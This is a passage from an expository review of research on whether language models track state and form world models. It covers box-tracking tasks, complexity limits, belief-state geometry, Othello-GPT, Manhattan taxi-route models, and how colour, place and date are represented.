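Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained transformers on sequences of 100 such rearrangements of three or five objects. The models had to give the resulting order after every step. A model that applied one rearrangement per layer would run out of layers, but merging rearrangements is faster. The first two swaps in the table can be merged without knowing what the boxes contain: the contents of Box 1 go to Box 3, those of Box 2 go to Box 1, and those of Box 3 go to Box 2. The first round of merging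 combines neighbouring pairs, the next combines pairs of pairs, and so on. Since L rounds cover 2^L rearrangements, seven rounds are enough for 100.

The trained models appeared to use this method. The accuracy of probes for the current order grew roughly exponentially from layer to layer, and copying hidden states between sequences produced the pattern expected from merging. Some models first computed whether the number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the 120 possible orders of five objects. These models generally did worse on longer sequences than models that used only merging.

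Transformers can therefore learn to compose changes across layers, even though Code Llama and Llama 3.1 did not seem to with the boxes. Tang and colleagues suspect that naming the objects in the instructions removes the incentive to learn to do this. The training also differed, because ordinary text rarely includes a correct description of the situation after every sentence. Li and colleagues leave open whether models use the same method for situations described in natural language.

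### The depth limit and written steps

Merging needs another round each time the sequence doubles in length, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot fully merge sequences beyond some length. Complexity theory suggests that no cleverer method can avoid this problem. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) showed that transformers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, provided the number of digits they compute with grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length. These are roughly the problems that can be solved in a fixed number of parallel steps, however long the input is. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extended the result to far higher precision than any practical model uses.

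Tracking arbitrary rearrangements of five objects is one of the hardest problems in a class called NC¹, which allows the number of steps to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Complexity theorists generally assume that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track five objects through sequences of every length. A fixed number of layers is enough for three objects. The limit also doesn't prevent a sufficiently deep model from tracking five objects through 100 swaps, or any other particular number.

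Tang and colleagues, citing later work by Merrill and Sabharwal among others, note that writing out intermediate steps relaxes the limit. If a model writes down the current order after each swap, it can work out the next order from that text and one more swap, no matter how many swaps came before.

The limit matters more for some kinds of update than for others. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes four kinds, with examples from programming: setting a variable once, overwriting it with a new value, changing it relative to its old value (x = x + 5), and swapping two variables. Most instructions in the boxes task resemble the first two. Kim and Schuster's harder instruction to move "the contents" of one box to another is closer to a swap, because it refers to objects without naming them.

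Small transformers trained on these tasks failed to master swaps even at the lengths they had trained on. The models that Li and colleagues trained succeeded, but they were given the correct order after every step, which makes learning easier. Models that carry a state forward from token to token did learn the swaps at the training lengths. The benchmark also included Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna. All four did well on the two easier kinds of update but fell to chance on the two harder ones when the texts reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

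### What a character believes

A character in a story can also have a false belief about the situation. In a classic psychological test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A reader has to keep track of both where the marble is and where Sally thinks it is.

The stories about Bob and Carla are a simpler version of this. Neither character can see what the other does, so the right answer to "What does Bob believe is in Carla's cup?" is "unknown". The reader knows the cup contains coffee, but Bob's information state leaves its contents open. If the text adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the right answer becomes "coffee".

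Prakash and colleagues found that Llama 3 uses a third look-back for this, based on a marker for who can see whom. They took hidden states from a story in which one character can see the other, copied them into a story in which that character cannot, and checked whether the answer changed from "unknown" to the drink. Copying the states on the sentence about visibility worked in layers 10 to 23. Copying the states on the question and answer worked after layer 31. Between those ranges, copying either set alone failed, but copying both worked. This is consistent with the two places holding matching copies of a reference, since changing only one copy would break the match.

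Because the stories have only two characters, the researchers could not establish exactly what this look-back retrieves, though the results fit a marker for the character being observed. The stories also test ignorance more than false belief. Each container's contents never change, so a model can answer by working out which facts a character has access to. Sally's case is harder because the model has to keep both the marble's old location and its new one. The researchers found the same mechanism in BigToM, an existing collection of stories about beliefs, but the detailed evidence comes from the simpler stories.

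### Is an answer assembled on demand a representation?

In the boxes experiments, the model doesn't seem to represent the current contents of all seven boxes together. It has information about the starting contents and the instructions, and it works out the contents of one box when the text requires it. The errors are also evidence against a representation of the boxes. If removing a pill from one box makes another pill disappear from a different box, the model has suppressed the word "pill" instead of updating a box.

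However, because of the causal mask, a model's hidden states on a story are the same whatever question follows. The markers that Feng and Steinhardt edited were therefore there before the question, and editing them changed the answers about both people consistently. Prakash and colleagues point out that this makes sense, because a model that reads a story before the question can't work out every possible answer in advance, but it can store the facts in a form that makes them easy to find. These markers meet Harding's three criteria: they carry information about which fact belongs to which person, the model uses them, and they can be wrong.

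The evidence against a running record is also incomplete. The probes for the location of every object used only the hidden state on the last word, so they would miss the locations if the model stored each one at a different token. Tang and colleagues checked the box labels within the instructions, but only with linear probes on the last layer. The failed replications of the turtle experiment suggest that human readers don't keep a complete record either.

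There is strong evidence that these models represent facts that stay as the text first described them. When facts change, the models seem to represent the original facts and the events, and then briefly represent the contents of one box when the task requires it, rather than maintaining a model of the whole situation. Transformers can maintain such a model, since one trained on taxi routes keeps a running estimate of its position.

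A model that works out each answer separately might list the apple both when asked about Box 1 and when asked about Box 0, whereas a model with a running record would place it in exactly one box. Researchers could test for this by asking about all seven boxes after the same text and counting how many objects appear twice or not at all. A model that writes out the contents of every box after each instruction should make fewer such errors, because every answer can draw on the same list.

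## Whether models recover the world behind their training data

A text about seven boxes mentions the boxes, but a record of an Othello game doesn't describe the board, and a taxi driver's directions don't include the map. A model that learns to continue such sequences may have formed an internal representation of the board or the map, or it may have learned to continue them without one.

### World models, lookup tables and heuristics

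A world model is an internal representation of how a domain is structured and changes, which a system uses to predict or act. It is broader than a situation model. In a board game, a situation model represents the current position, while a world model also covers what stays the same from game to game, such as the board's layout and the effect of each move.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, proposed a minimal definition that experiments can test. A network contains a world model if a simple function, usually a linear one, turns its hidden states into a simplified description of the world. For a robot vacuum cleaner, this could be its position on a floor plan. They add conditions to exclude trivial cases:

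- The description must not be just as easy to read off from the input.
- It must not be easy to read off from the output, either. A network trained to label reviews as positive or negative obviously has information about sentiment.
- To count as a causal world model, it must also help determine what the network does.

This definition only requires the network to represent the current state of the world, not to simulate what would happen if it acted differently.

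A lookup table could give the position after every possible sequence of moves in tic-tac-toe. It would never make a mistake, but Li and colleagues think it would be unhelpful to say that the table has a model of the game. They care about how a system gets its answers, partly because this affects whether it will succeed on new cases.

Heuristics are harder to distinguish from a world model. For example, a network trained on Othello might use the rule that an empty square next to an opponent's disc is often a legal move. It could combine hundreds of such rules without working out the whole position. It could also use heuristics alongside a world model, or use many small rules to work out the position itself.

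### The argument from prediction

Any good predictor arguably needs something like a world model. A perfect predictor has to distinguish pasts that lead to different futures, so it has to keep track of what the past reveals about anything unseen that affects the future.

Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and keeps tossing it. Coin A lands heads with probability 0.9 and coin B with probability 0.2. The predictor sees only the tosses. After one head, the probability of coin A is

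(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82

and the probability that the next toss is heads is 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.2 ≈ 0.77.

| Tosses so far | Probability of coin A | Probability of heads next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Heads | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Heads, heads | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Tails | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Heads, tails (in either order) | 0.36 | 0.45 |

A predictor that used only the last toss would give the same forecast after "heads", "heads, heads" and "tails, heads", although the correct forecasts are 0.77, 0.87 and 0.45.

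Researchers call the probabilities of the unseen states a belief state, without implying that the predictor believes anything in the ordinary sense. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024), the general rule for updating it is:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here η lists the current probabilities of the unseen states. The matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability that each unseen state produces token x and is followed by each possible next state. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the results, and dividing by that total makes the new probabilities sum to 1. The coins are a simple case because the unseen state never changes.

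Some information in a sequence helps only with later predictions. Suppose a sequence consists of two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but a predictor that discarded it could not predict the third.

The argument has a gap, however, because a predictor needs to keep only the distinctions that matter for prediction. In the coin example, it can discard the order in which the head and tail came up. If coin A could be either copper or silver and both versions landed the same way, predicting the tosses would never require information about the metal. Shai and colleagues also point out that infinitely many mechanisms can produce the same sequences. At best, a perfect predictor recovers the simplest structure that accounts for the data, which may leave out much of the world.

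The argument also concerns perfect predictors, and it leaves open where they store the information. A transformer could recount the heads for each forecast instead of storing a running total. For this reason, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that next-token training does not guarantee a hidden state that summarises everything relevant about the past.

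### Belief states in small transformers

Small transformers seem to form such summaries. Shai and colleagues generated sequences from a source with three unseen states and three tokens. A belief state assigns a probability to each unseen state. Because the three probabilities add up to 1, each belief state can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The belief states for all possible sequences form a fractal in this triangle.

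After a transformer was trained to predict the next token, a linear map from its hidden states to the correct belief states reproduced the fractal, even for sequences not used to fit the map. Shuffling which belief state went with which sequence made the map send every point to the middle of the triangle.

The researchers also used the source with two random bits and a third that depends on them. An observer who starts without knowing which bit comes next in the cycle can have 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next token. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) much better than differences in the next-token forecasts (R² = 0.31). The model had evidently kept information useful only for predicting later tokens. In this case, the researchers had to combine the hidden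 states from all layers to find the pattern.

The update rule works one token at a time, but attention processes all the earlier tokens at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found that attention approximates the rule by adding a separate correction for each earlier token. In the two-coin example, seeing heads once raises the probability of coin A by 0.32, so adding that correction twice would give 0.5 + 0.32 + 0.32 = 1.14, which is too large to be a probability. In the one-layer transformers they studied, the hidden states after attention had the distorted pattern predicted by this kind of addition, and the feed-forward network then turned it into the correct pattern.

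These sources had at most five unseen states. The real world has vastly more, and a model could not store a probability for every combination. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models avoid this problem by tracking parts of the world separately. The paper's source combined five processes, each with a three-dimensional state. Tracking every combination takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, but tracking each process separately takes only 5 × 2 = 10. The hidden states ended up using about 10, although the network had room for more.

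Even when the processes depended on each other in ways that separate tracking could not capture, the models first tracked them separately, which reduced accuracy, and added dimensions later. This is like labelling the key and the apple each as "unknown" when the reader knows that exactly one of them is in the chest.

The evidence from natural text is weaker. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had Google's Gemma 2 write ordinary text while a hidden setting nudged its word choice. The setting had eight values arranged in a ring and occasionally moved to a neighbouring value. A linear probe on the hidden states of a small transformer trained on this text identified the current value 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the process. But a model trained on text in which the setting jumped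 to any other value did nearly as well, so most of this success came from recognising how each value affects the words. The clearer difference was that only the first model arranged its representations of the eight values in the order of the ring.

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched a version of Gemma 2 trained on ordinary text for groups of features that together encode a mixture of possibilities. In 5 of 13 candidate groups, the mixture predicted the next token better than any single feature did. None of the three randomly formed control groups passed this test. Only one of the five also scored high when Levinson edited it, and a control group scored nearly as high. It is still unclear how far the results from small models apply to language models in general.

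### A board that the model never saw

Othello has a larger world with known rules. Players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, but a list of moves does not record which ones.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. They did not give it the rules, the board or any information about which squares are neighbours. In new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorising games could not explain this, because when they chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, a model trained on the remaining games made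 illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than on a network with random weights. Probes that were small neural networks were wrong only 1.7% of the time on the best layer, compared with about 26% on the random network.

To test whether Othello-GPT used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its hidden states until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reports that the model then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, even when no sequence of legal moves could produce that board. Each set of predicted moves contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the edit. This is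 strong evidence that the model used the information, because it cannot have learned from its training games which moves are legal on a board that never occurs.

Nanda and colleagues also explained why the linear probes had failed. Othello-GPT represents a disc as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player whose turn it is. The same direction therefore means "black" on one turn and "white" on the next, so a linear probe cannot use it to identify colours across turns. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate. Adding one of these directions to the hidden states changed the predicted moves about as reliably as the more complicated original edits.

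Othello-GPT's internal board does not explain everything the model does. From about the middle of the game, the model often identified all the legal moves in a layer before the first one where a probe could read the whole board correctly. Late in the game, many of the few empty squares are legal moves, so a local rule such as "empty and surrounded by my discs" may be enough to find them. But editing the internal board late in the game still changed the model's moves as expected. In their paper on definitions, Li and colleagues accept that the model uses "a variety of brittle heuristics" alongside its world model, and that a world model may explain only part of a network's behaviour.

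### A map with impossible streets

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argued that a model can appear to have recovered a world when it has not. They proved that a model whose next-token predictions are all exactly right has recovered the rules, but showed that a model that is almost always right may still be far from recovering them. Their example is a version of Connect-4 with seven columns, each holding 1,000 discs, in which players continue until the board is full. A column is a legal choice until it is full, so a program that always gives every column the same probability is right in more than 99% of positions, even though it uses no information about the board.

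They therefore tested longer continuations. If two sequences lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both (compression). If they lead to different states and a continuation is possible from only one of those states, the model should allow it only after the sequence that leads to that state (distinction).

Their main test used taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "southwest". The researchers trained one model on shortest routes, a second on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third on random walks through the city. The table shows the three models' scores. In the detour test, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's choice with the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability.

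| Training routes | Next turn legal | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest | 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 6% | 0% |
| Shortest, with changes | 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% | 51% |

The percentages for legal turns are rounded, and no model made only legal turns. Without detours, 96% to 99% of complete routes were valid, and the first model found the shortest route 97% of the time. However, that model could not recover from a few wrong turns.

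Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. They used real streets wherever possible and added false ones only when a route required them. The resulting map included streets that ran east but were labeled northwest by the model, and others that would have to pass over other streets. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, and the map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one. They concluded that occasional errors in following an accurate map could not explain the model's routes.

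The same tests gave mixed results for Othello. The model trained on random games did well, but another that Li and colleagues had trained on tournament games usually treated two openings differently even when they led to the same board. It also failed immediately when the researchers forced it to make unexpected moves. Random games and random walks cover many more situations than expert play or efficient routes, so a model trained on them is more likely to learn the general rules.

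### Opening the taxi model

Beckmann and colleagues found a much better map in the random-walk model's hidden states than the one its routes implied. For each intersection, they averaged the hidden states from rides passing through it and subtracted the overall average. They could use the resulting directions to identify the taxi's position on new rides, and this worked at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

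To test whether the model used these directions, they subtracted the direction for the taxi's current intersection and added the one for another intersection next to the destination. In 200 cases, the model then chose the correct turn for the new position 93% of the time, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when they used the directions of random intersections.

A map must also represent which intersections are connected. The researchers inserted the direction for one intersection, gave the model a turn, and checked which of the 4,516 intersection directions grew most. The direction for the correct next intersection grew most for 76.6% of the streets tested and was among the top five for 93.3%. Probes that predicted the next intersection from the model's state on ordinary rides were right 89.2% of the time, even when they had not been trained on rides through the starting intersection.

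The model represents the direction of the destination separately. Without this "compass", more than 99% of its turns remained legal, but its success rate in reaching distant destinations fell from 94% to 23%. Following legal streets and heading toward a destination are therefore different abilities, and a test of legal turns measures only the ability to follow streets.

Beckmann and colleagues trace the failures to overlap between the directions for different intersections. The hidden state has 1,600 dimensions, but most of the variation among the intersection directions is in 244 of them. The angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour averages about 48 degrees, so a signal of strength 100 for the right intersection also registers as about 67 for the neighbour. Normally the right intersection still has the strongest signal. If that signal becomes weak and noisy, the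 signal for a wrong intersection can become stronger, and the model may then make a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection but impossible where the taxi is.

Such mix-ups are often harmless, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions. They are more harmful late in a ride when the destination is still far away. This combination made up 0.1% of the states in ordinary rides but 5.4% of those in the rides used to draw the map. More than half of the illegal moves occurred in these states. The random errors in Vafa and colleagues' control were not concentrated in this way, so the control does not rule out that the model had a good map but misread it.

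Strengthening the signal for the correct intersection after every turn raised the share of rides without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%. The compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and success on detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. These improvements support the explanation, but the scores are still well below perfect, so weak position signals may not be the only problem.

### What survives of the criticism

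A model can produce the same route by using a bad map correctly or by using a good one incorrectly, so behaviour alone cannot show which mechanism produced it. Nor does making legal moves show that a model represents the board, since the uniform Connect-4 program makes almost no illegal moves and has no representation of the board.

For the models trained on shortest routes, however, the internal evidence supports Vafa and colleagues. When Beckmann and colleagues applied their main tests to these two models, they could reliably identify the taxi's position for only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections, and their probes for the next intersection were right 23.5% and 12.2% of the time. Both models had a working compass, though, and seem to have learned to head towards a destination without learning an accurate map. That would explain why they planned good routes but failed after a detour.

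The two groups also use different definitions. Vafa and colleagues say a model recovers a world only if it allows exactly the sequences that are possible there. The random-walk model failed this standard, whatever its hidden states contain. Beckmann and colleagues count the map as recovered and treat locating the taxi on it as a separate ability. I find this more informative because it shows what went wrong and how to reduce the errors. But navigating with the model requires both abilities, so the behavioural tests still measure something important.

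### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A model can also track the state of a world without learning the law that governs it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions accurately. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational forces on the planets, which should have been easy if it already represented Newton's law. But the equation that best fit its force predictions made no physical sense, and it changed when they used a different sample of solar systems.

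This fits the gap in the argument from prediction. Kepler could describe planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them with a force that weakens with the square of the distance. If the ellipse is enough to predict a planet's next position, training does not require the model to represent a force. Newton's law becomes useful when the task changes, for example from predicting positions to predicting forces.

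The lesson from Manhattan also applies here. Failure after further training is evidence about what a model can easily transfer to a new task, but the model might represent some of the relevant physics without using it. Researchers would have to examine its hidden states to find out. Still, the result is a problem for anyone who hopes to discover laws of nature simply by training a model to predict observations.

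### Training a model to predict its own next state

If ordinary training doesn't require a compact world model, a different training objective might encourage one. Teoh and colleagues use next-latent prediction, which adds a small network that predicts the transformer's next hidden state from its current hidden state and the next token. The transformer is trained to produce hidden states that make this prediction possible, while also learning to predict tokens as usual.

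They prove that if both kinds of prediction are perfect, the hidden state must be a belief state. This is because the current hidden state gives the probabilities for the next token, and together with that token it gives the next hidden state. Repeating these two steps gives the probabilities of every possible future, so the current hidden state must contain everything the past reveals about the future.

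On the random walks through Manhattan, the method raised the compression score from 0.65 to 0.71. With random detours on 75% of turns, it raised the share of valid routes from 85% to 95%. Training a model to predict several tokens ahead worked just as well for detours but did not improve compression. In a separate comparison of smaller models by Beckmann and colleagues, next-latent prediction raised probe accuracy for the next intersection from 81.9% to 94.8%.

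The effect on ordinary language was much smaller. For models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on web text, the average score on standard tests rose from 58.8% to 59.2%. Those tests may not depend much on a compact world model, or the models may have been too small to benefit.

### The view that there is no world model at all

Elan Barenholtz, a cognitive scientist, denies that language models contain any model of the world. In Barenholtz's view, language has enough structure of its own to generate the next word from the words before it, so the success of language models gives no reason to think they represent anything outside language.

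Barenholtz is right that producing text successfully is not enough to establish a world model. The uniform Connect-4 program and the taxi models trained on shortest routes show that good predictions can be misleading. Some of the internal evidence is also inconclusive. Li and colleagues point out that simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of some facts, such as which city is the capital of which country. Finding these facts, or even a rough map of real places, in a language model therefore does not show that the network worked them out.

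But Othello-GPT is hard to reconcile with the general claim that a self-contained sequence needs no model of what produced it. It was trained only on moves, and the colours on the board are not a simple linear function of those moves. The network still computed the colours, and editing its representation of them changed its predictions. The objection that the board is only a pattern in the moves, and not part of the world, concerns what the network's states refer to, not whether the network has an internal model of the process that produced its data.

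A defender of Barenholtz could more plausibly say that Othello and Manhattan are poor guides to language. These worlds are small and follow fixed rules, and each model trained on millions of sequences from a single domain. Li and colleagues suspect that general-purpose systems have at most "local" world models, which work only for particular kinds of input. A language model might represent boxes or street directions well and rely on word patterns elsewhere. That would rule out a single unified world model, but it would still contradict the claim that language models have no world model at all.

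## Colour, place and time learned from words

Text can teach a model how colours relate to each other, for example that orange lies between red and yellow, because people tend to use the names of similar colours in similar ways. Knowing these relations is different from knowing how red looks. Experiments can test whether a model has learned the relations, but they don't settle whether a system that has never seen red lacks something it needs to think about red.

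Places and dates raise this problem less, because most of what we can know about a location or date is how it relates to others. Questions about them also have exact answers, so a model's knowledge of them is easy to test.

### Comparing two tables of distances

To compare relations directly, researchers use representational similarity analysis. They measure how different each pair of colours looks to people and how far apart a model's vectors for the two colour names are, then check whether the two sets of distances agree on which pairs are close. The numbers below are made up.

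| Pair | Perceived distance | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| red and orange | 40 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| orange and yellow | 50 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| red and yellow | 85 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The units differ, so only the order matters. A common measure of agreement is Kendall's τ:

τ = (comparisons that agree − comparisons that disagree) / all comparisons

Three distances allow three comparisons. Model A matches human viewers on all of them, so τ = 1. Model B gets two right because it has red and orange as the closest pair, but it gets the third wrong by placing yellow closer to red than to orange. Its τ is (2 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.33.

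If orange were exactly halfway between red and yellow, we could swap "red" and "yellow" in Model A without changing its table. A larger set of colours has fewer such symmetries, but even a perfect match only places each colour relative to the others.

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) applied this method to 18 common English colour names. They took the perceived distances from CIELAB, a coordinate system in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look. For the other table, they put each colour name into the same simple sentences and averaged the model's hidden states.

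In its best layer, BERT reached τ = 0.24, meaning that about 62% of the comparisons agreed and 38% disagreed. The match is weak but unlikely to be chance, and it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. The smallest BERT they tested reached only 0.08. fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context, nearly equalled the best BERT result at 0.23, and simple counts of neighbouring words scored 0.11 to 0.17. Most of what BERT had learned about colour was therefore available from word associations alone.

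The match between BERT and CIELAB came mainly from broad groups of colours. In both, violet was close to purple, lavender and pink and far from olive and black, but the order within such groups did not match consistently. Warm colours matched better than cool ones, and colour names that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army", matched worse.

Abdou and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the CIELAB coordinates of 330 colour chips. The probes did much better, but so did probes on fastText and on the word counts. One likely reason is that each chip's vector was an average of the vectors for the names people had given it, weighted by how many people chose each name. Similar chips get similar mixtures of names, so the probes might have done fairly well even with arbitrary vectors for the names. The comparison of distances is better evidence.

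### Learning to name colours and directions from a few examples

If a model has learned how colours relate, it should work out the whole colour space from a few fixed points. Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested this with GPT-2 and GPT-3 in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*. Each prompt paired colour names with RGB codes, the three numbers that tell a screen how much red, green and blue to show. The examples included the six primary and secondary colours and 57 shades from one region, such as the reds. The model then had to name a colour from another region, such as navy blue. In similar tests with compass directions, the prompt showed small grids of zeros with a single 1, labelled "north" or "east", and the model had to name positions such as south.

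Web pages contain many tables of colour codes, so GPT-3 could have answered from memory. Patel and Pavlick therefore rotated the colour space, which gave "red" the code of some other colour but left the distances between colours unchanged. They also scrambled the names at random, which destroyed these relations. The table shows how often the largest GPT-3 model answered correctly for words that were not in the examples.

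| | Original | Rotated | Scrambled | Guessing a word of the right kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left, right, top and so on | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% | under 1% |

GPT-3 did about as well in the rotated worlds as in the original, and much worse in the scrambled ones, so it was probably using relations it had learned from text. The paper's text gives the result for colours as above 40%, but its table gives 23%. The GPT-2 models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, mostly did no better than guessing on the directions.

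The colour test accepted any answer that was part of the full name, so "blue" was correct for "navy blue", and "blue" was in the prompt. A model could therefore score by repeating the name of the nearest example, which would work in a rotated world but not in a scrambled one. Patel and Pavlick report the same trends, with lower scores, when they counted only exact answers. The compass result is more convincing, because "north" and "east" are not part of "south" or "west".

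### Coordinates and dates in Llama 2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether Meta's Llama 2 represents locations and dates. They ran tens of thousands of place names, people's names, artwork titles and headlines through the model and saved the hidden state on the last token of each. They then trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude, or a date, from these hidden states, and tested the probes on examples left out of the training.

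They measured success with R²:

R² = 1 − (the probe's squared errors) / (squared errors from always guessing the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that is no better than guessing the average scores 0.

| What the probe predicts | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Llama 2, 70 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Location of places worldwide | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Location of places in the United States | 0.80 | 0.86 |
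| Location of places in New York City | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Year a historical figure died | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Release date of a song, film or book | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Date of a news headline | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Probe scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Small neural networks scored only slightly higher than linear probes, so the information was easy to read out. Scores were poor for New York, where many of the entries were obscure schools, bridges and public buildings.

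These scores do not establish that Llama 2 has a map. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that the model might only store which country a place is in. The countries' locations would then be stored only in the probe, which could learn to add 47 degrees of latitude for "in France" and subtract 25 for "in Australia". Such a probe would put every French town in the middle of France.

Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes without any places from one country and then tested them on that country. For each place, the error was the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random predictions would score 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out of training. The probes tended to place the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak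 evidence that the model represents space itself, because it could instead store larger regions that cross borders.

### A map or a list of countries?

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated part of this study with static word vectors, which do not change with context. The strongest version used one vector for each Wikipedia article, learned from the words around links to that article and from the articles it is linked with. The table covers the places that have such a vector. The third column is the correlation between predicted and true latitude within a country.

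| Source of the vectors | R², latitude and longitude | Correlation within countries | Median error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GloVe, average of the words in the name | 0.48, 0.55 | 0.07 | 3,480 km |
| One vector per Wikipedia article | 0.79, 0.79 | 0.25 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77, 0.81 | 0.21 | 1,192 km |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89, 0.90 | 0.36 | 758 km |

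On a similar set of places, guessing the average location of each place's country gives an R² of about 0.96, which is better than any of these. Most of Llama 2's advantage over static vectors comes from assigning places to the right country. Similarly, for dates, knowing only the century of a person's death gives an R² that rounds to 1.00. When Barenholtz left whole continents out of the training, every kind of vector did worse than guessing the average location of the missing places.

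A high R² therefore doesn't prove that a model has a map, but the same study contains evidence that Llama 2 represents more than which country each place is in. Its median error is less than a third of the article vectors' error. Pythia's is half as large as theirs, even though its R² is about the same, which is possible because R² depends heavily on the worst errors. Barenholtz also removed everything from Llama 2's hidden states that could be predicted linearly from the country. A new probe trained on what was left had a correlation of 0.55 with latitude within countries, compared with the 0.36 in the table. The original probe probably did not use this information because getting the country right reduced its error more.

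The United States scores in the earlier table also come from within a single country, and Barenholtz did not reanalyse them. They could reflect knowledge of which state a place is in, so the same doubt applies on a smaller scale. Barenholtz concludes only that we cannot tell from successful decoding whether language models have world models, and does not claim that they lack them.

### Why word counts contain maps and calendars

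It may seem odd that static word vectors contain any geography. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how it gets there. Static vectors mostly summarise how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict:

association = log(P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j)))

If "ski" and "December" each appear in 1% of short stretches of text, they would appear together in 0.01% by chance. If they actually appear together in 0.03%, their association is log 3 ≈ 1.1.

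Karkada and colleagues found that the association between two months depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. They proved that when this holds, the main directions of the word vectors place the months on a circle:

position of month m = (cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12))

Associations between months give a circle, with January next to December and opposite July. Associations between historical years give an open curve, and those between US states give a rough map. Researchers found similar shapes in the hidden states of language models. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fitted curves of this general kind to release dates and a surface to the locations of US places.

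A model can learn that July follows June from text that never says so, which helps answer the objection that models learn such facts because text states them outright. When Karkada and colleagues deleted all information about how often two months occur together, the vectors for the months still formed a circle in the right order. Words such as "ski" and "beach" are more common near some months than others, and a handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the months' order.

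Word associations reflect how places are laid out, so they differ less from a map of the world than Barenholtz's contrast between the two suggests. Static vectors are evidence that people's talk contains a lot of geography, but they are also a reason for caution about whether a transformer does anything with geography beyond storing associations. The same is true of dates. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) describes text vectors that put a collection of political speeches in nearly the right chronological order (τ = 0.87), but grammar also changes over the years, so the vectors may reflect when people used a style rather than when events happened.

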